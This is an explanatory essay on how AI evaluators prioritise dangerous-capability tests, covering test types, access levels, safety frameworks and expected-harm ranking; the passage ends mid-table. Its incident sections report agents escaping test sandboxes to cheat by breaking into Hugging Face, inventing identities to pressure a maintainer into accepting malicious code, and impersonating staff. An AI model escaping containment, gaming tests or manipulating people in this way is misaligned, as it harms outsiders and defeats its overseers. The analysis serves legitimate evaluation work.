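# Choosing which dangerous AI capabilities to evaluate first

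## The choice an evaluator faces

Dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, such as a large cyberattack or the release of a pathogen. A person might use the model to cause the harm, or the model might act on its own. AI companies test their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also test them. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add before release.

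Evaluators have to choose what to test for because they cannot test for everything. The list of ways a capable general-purpose model might contribute to a disaster is long and open-ended. A serious test of any one of them can take weeks of skilled work, and outside evaluators have often had only a few days with a new model before its release.

### Five terms and a burglary

Burglary stands in here for much worse things, because most people know roughly how it works. Suppose a man with no criminal experience wants to rob houses and has a chatbot.

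A *threat model* describes a path from an AI system to a harm, including who or what acts, the steps involved, and where the system makes a difference. In this one, a beginner finds a house that looks empty, opens the front door quietly, takes the jewellery and sells it. He can find the house and carry the jewellery away without help, but the lock stops him, so the chatbot might matter at that step. Evaluators call such a step the *bottleneck*.

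A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that would make a severe harm easier to cause. Talking a beginner through picking a common door lock would count, but reciting the history of locksmithing would not, however well the model did it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a similar test, counting a skill as dangerous if it substantially weakens an existing barrier to a plausible attempt to do harm.

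A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a given thing, not whether it tends to. An evaluator might show the chatbot photographs of fifty locks and have a locksmith grade its instructions for opening them. Whether the chatbot would normally refuse depends on its propensities, and *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of propensities. Someone measuring capability would rather switch the refusals off, since the burglar may find a way around them.

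A *threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will act. For example, the chatbot's maker might announce that it will stop the chatbot from discussing lockpicking once half of all beginners can open a standard lock within an hour with its help.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, forty beginners might try to pick a lock, twenty with a chatbot and twenty with ordinary web search. If twelve chatbot users and five web searchers succeed, the uplift is 35 percentage points. If eleven web searchers succeed instead of five, because the web is full of lock-picking videos, the uplift is only 5 points. This kind of experiment is called an *uplift trial*.

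The answer also depends on whom the evaluator recruits. CSIS describes a ladder on which each actor starts with some rungs, such as money, skill, equipment or contacts. A model can add some of the missing rungs but not others, so a threat model has to name its actor. A professional locksmith gains nothing from the chatbot, and a beginner who gets the door open but knows nobody willing to buy stolen jewellery still can't sell it.

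### Four kinds of test

Evaluators publish few prices, but they give some hours, headcounts and durations, which are enough to rank the main kinds of test roughly by cost.

The cheapest evaluation is a set of questions with known answers. Most of the money goes to specialists who write and check the questions before the first run. In a review of its first year, AISI said that building its evaluation suites took thousands of staff hours, though this included much more than writing questions because the suites also covered agents and safeguards. Running a finished set on the next model takes little computing and hardly any staff time. These question sets measure knowledge. By 2025 frontier models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, according to AISI results that CSIS cites, but those scores don't show whether a person could do anything with the answers.

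Automated tasks for agents take more resources to run. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps by itself. According to *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026), each task comes as a container (a sealed software environment) holding a whole project, and the agent may make tens or hundreds of tool calls. Grading can need a second container and another model as judge. Rogge writes that the usual set-up includes keeping a laptop awake for a day.

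The tasks for cyberattacks are more elaborate. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. A July 2026 comparison of two ranges took 122 runs across seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). For hacking, a test like this comes much closer to the actual harm than a quiz does, because the whole attack happens on computers, whereas in biology the agent can't do the physical laboratory work.

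Agent tasks also become too easy as models improve. AISI built a new range, Zero Energy, for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range was a company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. It was AISI's hardest range to date, and both OpenAI models solved it.

Another option is expert red teaming, in which skilled people attack a system and improvise as they learn. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Assuming full-time work, the exercises took three and six person-weeks, and both revealed new vulnerabilities. The targets were monitoring systems, so these figures are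 only a loose guide to the effort needed to red team a model for, say, help with a bioweapon, which would also require people who know the biology. Red teaming is good at showing that a weakness exists, but when the attackers find nothing, it is hard to know whether there was nothing to find or they needed more time.

Uplift trials require the most resources because they need two groups of human participants, people to supervise and grade them, and, for biology, a working laboratory. They are also the only one of the four methods that directly measures what people can do with and without a model. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The size of that increase in percentage points depends on how many people succeeded with only the internet. With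 a hypothetical baseline of 20%, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% succeeded with the model; with a baseline of 2%, it would mean about 9%. Being able to write a protocol also doesn't mean being able to carry it out, and a 153-person laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the practical work. Developers had replaced those models by the time CSIS was writing in 2026, which is a recurring problem with slow tests.

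### Compute, staff and access

Three things limit how much of this an evaluator can do, and they behave differently.

Most compute, meaning processor time, goes to agent tasks, which need repeated runs because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computers alone could shift scores on coding tasks by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. An evaluator with too little computing capacity may therefore get scores that partly reflect the limits of its own servers. But evaluators can buy more compute, so a larger budget fixes most of these problems.

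Evaluators can also use money to hire staff, but hiring takes longer. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work including autonomous capabilities, monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations. That much money can pay for many staff over a few years, but it would do little to help an evaluator who learns four days before a model's release that testing it requires a virologist.

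Developers decide whether to give evaluators access to unreleased models. AISI gets its models under voluntary agreements with the companies (Country News, *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). The American government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The autumn of 2026 showed that an evaluator can lose such access quickly, for reasons unrelated to its staff or computers. On September 9, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to AISI. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. The Trump administration had asked developers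 not to share new models with AISI before release, but had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Evaluators' access to models also varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, based on how deeply the evaluator can access the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has.

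| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What becomes testable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 ("black-box") | Put questions to the model and read its output and written reasoning; use versions without safety training; turn filters off | The model's standing instructions, hazardous topics in its training data, how its safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses, and a rough estimate of what the model can do with refusals out of the way |
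| AL2 ("grey-box") | All of AL1, plus retraining the model on the evaluator's own data and seeing the probability it gave to each possible next word | Also its deployment settings and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | What the model could do after someone retrained it for harm; more precise scores; targeted attacks on safeguards |
| AL3 ("white-box") | All of AL2, plus viewing and altering the model's internal activity, and full access to its filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Capabilities that questioning misses, including ones the model conceals by underperforming on purpose |

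In a fourth situation, below AL1, the evaluator has no access before release and tests the public product. The product's safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent the evaluator from doing enough runs for a reliable score.

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that as appropriate for most evaluations. But outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so some real evaluations have had less time than even the lowest level calls for. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. At the other end of the scale, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model as of January 2026. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible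 for developers. They matched their levels to the code based on their own reading of it, and acknowledge that others may read it differently.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct a model's size and design, and notes on how to defeat a filter are dangerous if they leak. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. With a 20-day window, the company may also release a different version from the one evaluators tested. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can keep the model on their own servers, use accounts that expire and bind evaluators by contract, as companies in other industries do with auditors. There is some precedent for generous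 terms in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. In return, they approved which of that information METR could publish.

One kind of access to a model mostly cannot substitute for another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off) is very hard to find by questioning a model, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. So at AL1, some threats are not worth testing for, however serious they are, because the available test would reveal almost nothing about them. Deeper access can also save compute, because an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples for the same precision.

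### Tests that cause trouble of their own

To measure a dangerous capability properly, evaluators usually have to remove the model's safeguards and let it attempt the dangerous task. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

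AISI had its own incident a week later, while comparing two cyber ranges. Its staff had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28 AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

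In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

This is AISI's account of its own failure, and AISI was still planning an independent review by METR when it published. The account is still fairly critical. Some task instructions contained errors that led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre seemed to have the lack of live monitoring in mind when he warned against relying on detection after the fact, in a comment quoted in *Frontier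 Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

AISI stopped the related evaluations, cut off internal access to the most capable models and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that most evaluation could resume that week with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. For about two months, the institute could not run the tests most relevant to the fastest-moving threat. It also had less capacity for other work because several of its teams were working on security. Mythos 5.1 was released in the middle of the pause, without AISI testing.

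Other evaluators face the same hazard. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents being evaluated by another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. An evaluator deciding whether to run a test therefore has to consider the resources needed to contain it and the chance that an accident will shut down other work.

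### What has to be decided

A hypothetical evaluator has six staff and ten threats on its list. For each threat, running an existing question set takes half a person-week, agent tasks take two person-weeks, and red teaming takes three, as in METR's smaller exercise. Doing all three takes 5.5 person-weeks for one threat and 55 for all ten.

With four weeks of access, the team has 24 person-weeks. It can evaluate three threats fully, run agent tasks and question sets on two more, and run only a question set on each of the other five. With one week, it has six person-weeks, enough to examine one threat thoroughly and a second briefly, or all ten briefly. In either case, it can't run an uplift trial unless it started recruiting long before it got access to the model.

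More generally, let $d_i$ be the depth of testing for threat $i$, from nothing at all up to an uplift trial. Each depth uses some compute $c(d_i)$ and some staff time $s(d_i)$, and requires some level of access $a(d_i)$. The evaluator needs

$$\sum_i c(d_i) \le C, \qquad \sum_i s(d_i) \le S, \qquad a(d_i) \le A \text{ for every } i,$$

where $C$ and $S$ are its budgets and $A$ is the access it has. Compute and staff time add up across threats, so spending on one threat takes from another. Access works as a ceiling on each test separately, and saving on one threat does nothing to raise it for the next. The length of the access window also enters through $S$, as the jump from 24 person-weeks to six shows.

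The evaluator must decide which threats to test, in what order, how thoroughly to test each one, and when to revisit the order. Order matters even when the budget covers every planned test, because access to the model can end early and a cheap first test may show that an expensive second one is unnecessary. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months. At that pace, a sensible order may be out of date within about six months.

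## What evaluators test now, and how threats got onto their lists

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits thought developers should test for. Five would help someone threaten other people or gain influence over them: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons. Two more, long-horizon planning and AI development (building or improving other AI systems), would make a model more useful for almost any of those. The last two matter mainly when the model acts on its own: situational awareness, which means that it can tell whether it is being tested, and self-proliferation, which means that it can escape its computer and pay for copies of itself.

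Shevlane and colleagues counted harm as "extreme" if it reached roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also included severe disruption of the social and political order, and one of their examples was a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse.

Two years later, the big developers had mostly settled on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes systems that pursue goals of their own or automate AI research. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member's safety framework covered at least two of the three. A safety framework is the policy in which a company says what risks it will test for and what it will do about them. The Forum's members then were Amazon, Anthropic,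 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The list shrank from nine items to three, but the broader headings still cover most of the nine. Cyber-offence and weapons became domains of their own. Self-proliferation and AI development fit under autonomous behaviour, as do planning, deception and situational awareness, at least when the model uses them against its developer. Persuasion and political strategy don't fit under any of the three.

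### The criteria for getting on the list

The Frontier Model Forum gives four features that a risk should have to belong in a safety framework:

- **Marginal risk.** The model makes the harm more likely or worse than existing tools, such as search engines, already do. A chatbot that only repeats what lock-picking videos show would fail here.
- **Severity and scale.** The harm could hit many people severely or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of the 2023 figure.
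- **A credible pathway.** Someone can describe how the model would lead to extreme harm. The path may be unlikely, but developers are supposed to avoid becoming too speculative.
- **Speed and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once it starts, so that nobody has time to react.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's criteria as plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four are close to the Forum's. The additional criterion, "measurable", requires that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that track the potential for the severe harm.

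The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle in other ways, including rules against using its products for political manipulation and investigations of misuse.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

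### Persuasion as a hard case

Whether persuasion belongs on the list depends a lot on how one reads the criteria.

Mass persuasion by AI seems like it should meet the marginal risk criterion, because OpenAI's definition of "net new" includes outcomes that someone could previously achieve only at a higher cost. Political parties, advertisers and propagandists were persuading people long before chatbots existed, but a model can hold millions of separate conversations, each tailored to one listener, for far less than a campaign would pay human staff to do it.

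Severity is less clear. Shevlane and colleagues counted damage to public discourse as extreme harm, but it's hard to express in casualties or dollars, the terms the Frontier Model Forum uses. The pathway to harm is also hard to trace. A model might change some voters' minds, which might change an election, which might bring in a government that does something terrible, but many other people and events affect the outcome at each step.

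Persuasion does worst on speed. Opinions usually shift over months or years, which gives opponents time to argue back. The speed criterion would exclude almost any slow-building harm, however large it might become, unless someone can show that the harm is irreversible. Some slow harms probably are irreversible; for example, a country that gradually loses its free press may not get it back.

There are decent arguments for leaving persuasion out. A safety framework mainly governs decisions before release, and a test before release can't reveal much about a harm that depends on who uses the model, on whom, and what else those people hear. Shevlane and colleagues gave roughly this reason for setting aside what they called structural risks, which depend especially on how a system interacts with society, but they kept persuasion on their list. Slow harms also leave time for a developer to watch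 how people use a model and respond after release, which would be too dangerous an approach for bioweapons.

A later response depends on somebody noticing the harm. If nobody measures how persuasive each new model is, a gradual increase will be easy to miss. The best evidence after release is in the developer's usage records, which outsiders mostly can't see.

Persuasion also plays a part in faster threats. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the agent carrying out a cyberattack used invented identities to press an open-source maintainer, and the bottleneck was getting that person to agree. A test range with no people in it would not have measured the agent's ability to persuade. Shevlane and colleagues wrote more generally in 2023 that the riskiest scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities.

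On balance, the case for omitting persuasion is good enough to keep it out of the most expensive pre-release testing, but not to leave it unmeasured. An evaluator can ask people for their views on a question, have them talk to the model, and ask again. This test needs participants but no laboratory, and repeating it with each new model would show whether the effect is growing. It would reveal much less about what happens to a country where everyone talks to such a model every day.

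### Do companies explain their choices?

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A criterion the framework doesn't mention gets 0%, a partial treatment gets 25%, and a moderate one gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

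| Company | Overall score | Score for identifying risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |

On covering known risks, one component of the risk identification score, OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Google DeepMind was the only company to include all four domains that Stelling and colleagues looked for, which were cyber-offence, CBRN, automated AI research and harmful manipulation.

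Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they left a risk out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including risks, but neither explained why the excluded categories fail them. So a reader of OpenAI's framework can't tell whether OpenAI excluded persuasion because it thinks the risk isn't severe enough, isn't measurable enough, or is too slow. Anyone who disagrees with the exclusion would need to know which, because evidence that settled one of these questions might be irrelevant to the others.

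None of the twelve companies published scores for the probability or severity of the risks it identified. Their frameworks therefore list threats but give little basis for ranking them.

These percentages measure what companies have written down, so a company with excellent internal reasoning and a short public document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, but did not judge whether the process is good. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

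The comparison between companies is more useful than the absolute scores, because the standard is deliberately ambitious. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47% for identifying risks, almost three times the median. This suggests most companies could explain themselves much better using practices that already exist.

### Do evaluators test what is easy to measure?

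There is some evidence that threats get onto the list because somebody has a convenient test for them, which would be worrying. OpenAI made measurability a condition for listing a threat. Cohere goes further and rejects radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it says studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This seems like a bad reason to drop a threat. If the methods for studying a threat are immature, nobody knows whether it's dangerous, and a developer might reasonably respond by paying for better methods.

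Public benchmarks also seem to cover risks unevenly. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks into the risk categories of the EU code. More than half of the relevant questions tested whether models make things up, which is easy to score with an answer key. None tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or develop AI autonomously.

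However, most of those benchmarks weren't designed to test for dangerous capabilities, so the count is a better guide to which public tests exist than to what specialist evaluators choose to test. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, the feasibility of laboratory plans, and offensive hacking. Several of these are close to subjects the public benchmarks missed.

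Biology is the best counterexample to the claim that ease of measurement decides what evaluators test. Realistic tests are slower and more expensive in biology than in any other domain, yet nearly all evaluators include it. If the claim were true, they would have dropped biology before they dropped persuasion.

A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Developers include obviously severe and fast threats even if they're hard to test, but the lack of a good test is one reason they drop threats whose severity is disputed. Convenience also affects which tests evaluators run within a domain, which is why biology has many question sets and few laboratory trials.

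### Who covers what in late 2026

According to Stanciuc, the White House completed the American government's voluntary testing framework by early August, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, and the framework consists of cybersecurity assessments. It therefore covers one of the three domains on which developers agree.

The US government's testing centre has changed its name twice since the start of 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses the new name.

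The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also said the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST has still posted some guidance under the new name, including a draft on how to run uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027.

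Many of the centre's public evaluations are of Chinese models. In July 2026 it worked with AISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment included ExploitBench, which gives a model a software vulnerability and requires it to develop a complete working attack. NIST also lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators can test such models without asking the developer for access, and can also retrain them or look inside them.

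At the American companies, the newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with some of an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late for problems that arise while the company is using the model internally. Such testing also misses risks that depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo, which tests models for scheming against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its main example is strong. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, so a test of the final version could not have prevented it.

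Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

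METR has already used high-level access to study how much AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, which an outsider could hardly test (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Other evaluators now know that someone has studied the question, but they have to take much of the answer on trust.

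OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, divided as follows.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether they attempt it, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
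| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

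Details of these assignments come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

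In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), another critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said outsiders find their blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

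Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September plan included having outsiders check whether its safeguards prevent uplift in cyber and biological domains. None of the four assignments in this first phase includes that check. Other outside groups may well be doing it under separate agreements, as they did for GPT-5, but an evaluator would be wrong to assume from the word "embedded" that biology is covered.

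### Choosing around other evaluators

An evaluator should care about all this because a test adds less when somebody else has already run a similar one. Suppose that a given test would reveal a dangerous capability, if the model has it, with probability $p$. If $k$ other teams have already run equally good tests, and their chances of missing the capability are independent, then one more test raises the chance that somebody finds it by

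$$p(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.7$, the first team adds 70 percentage points, a second adds 21, and a third about 6. On these numbers, testing a threat that one other team already covers is the better choice only if that threat matters more than three times as much as an uncovered one. In practice the gap is often larger, because teams that use the same question sets tend to miss the same things.

Evaluators should still overlap sometimes. A developer has a stake in the results of its own tests, so an independent repeat is worth more than the formula implies. Coverage can also disappear, as it did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. If a team doesn't publish, others can't tell how thorough it was, so they probably shouldn't treat the threat as covered.

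It also makes sense for evaluators to consider what they can test that others can't. Developers have usage records and versions of their models without safeguards. Government institutes can employ people cleared to see classified information about weapons. Embedded assessors can study training and internal use. A university group with no special access is badly placed to repeat AISI's cyber tests, but it could run persuasion experiments on public models, and most developers have left persuasion off their lists.

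For the hypothetical evaluator with six staff and ten threats, even a rough survey of other people's work would save at least as much time as it took. With one week of access, question sets on all ten threats would use five of its six person-weeks, leaving too little time for any deeper test. If the survey shows that other teams have published thorough tests of three of the threats, the evaluator can run question sets on the other seven in 3.5 person-weeks and use two of the remaining 2.5 to run agent tasks on one of those seven.

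## Ranking threats by expected harm

That leaves seven threats to choose among for one set of agent tasks. A natural choice is to test first for the threat with the highest *expected harm*, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk in the same two terms, following an international safety standard.

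### The part the model adds

Some of that harm would happen without the model, so the useful number for an evaluator is the marginal risk, meaning the rise in probability due to the model multiplied by the size of the harm:

$$M = (p_1 - p_0) \times H,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the model, $p_1$ is the probability with it, and $H$ is the harm if the event happens. If the model would also make the event worse, the formula becomes $p_1H_1 - p_0H_0$.

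Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached a certain level of skill in virology. Call this threat A. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, which gives

$$0.012 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200$$

expected deaths a year. This is a minimum, since 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic that counts.

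Threat B is a hypothetical cyberattack on hospitals. Suppose each attack kills 2,000 people, and a model raises the annual chance of an attack from 40% to 70%. The extra expected harm is $0.30 \times 2{,}000 = 600$ deaths a year, half the figure for threat A, so A ranks first.

The other obvious measures give different results. B's probability rises by 30 percentage points, and A's by only 1.2. Total expected harm with the model is nearly the same for both threats, at 1,500 deaths for A and 1,400 for B.

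Even with the right measure, the order is fragile. Changing a single estimate is often enough to reverse it:

| Change | Threat A | Threat B | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,200 | 600 | A |
| Each B attack kills 6,000, not 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | B |
| A's probability without AI is 1.1%, not 0.3% | 400 | 600 | B |
| Either event can happen more than once a year | about 1,210 | about 1,390 | B |
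| The average A epidemic kills 1 million | 12,000 | 600 | A |

The original figure of 600 is based on at most one B attack a year, while the row about repeated events allows for more. If attacks arrive at random and can repeat, a 40% chance of at least one in a year means an average of 0.51 attacks a year, and a 70% chance means 1.20, since the average is $-\ln(1-p)$. This change alone puts B ahead, even if every other estimate stays the same. An error of a factor of two or three in any of the estimates could change the ranking.

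Taking $p_1 - p_0$ from a conditional forecast also causes problems. A world in which AI has expert skill in virology probably differs from today's in other ways, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, and some of the 1.2 points may come from those differences. The forecast is also about whether any model has the capability, so if three models on the market already have it, a fourth adds much less than 1,200 expected deaths, unless it is easier to get or has weaker safeguards.

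How far apart do two threats have to be before their order means much? Suppose that an analyst is 90% confident that each estimate of $M$ is within a factor of $k$ of the truth, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. She can be 95% sure that A really exceeds B only if her estimate for A is at least

$$k^{\sqrt{2}}$$

times her estimate for B. For $k = 3$, that is about 4.7 times. For $k = 10$, which seems more realistic for AI threats, it is about 26 times. With errors that large, a two-to-one lead like A's gives only a 64% chance that A is really the bigger threat.

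If everything else is equal, a 64% chance is still a reason to test A first, but a weak one. If B's test costs half as much, or if another team has already tested for A, the evaluator should probably start with B. Sorting threats into a few groups whose expected harm differs by at least a factor of ten makes more sense than numbering them from one to ten. Expected harm doesn't measure how much a test could change anybody's decision, so that has to be considered separately.

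### Asking 272 experts

The simplest way to get the inputs is to ask people who study the threats. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this for 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of a project based at MIT. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and drew 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. The experts included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

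Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that nobody would add AI-specific protections ("business as usual"), and again assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

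Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. The five with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
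| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
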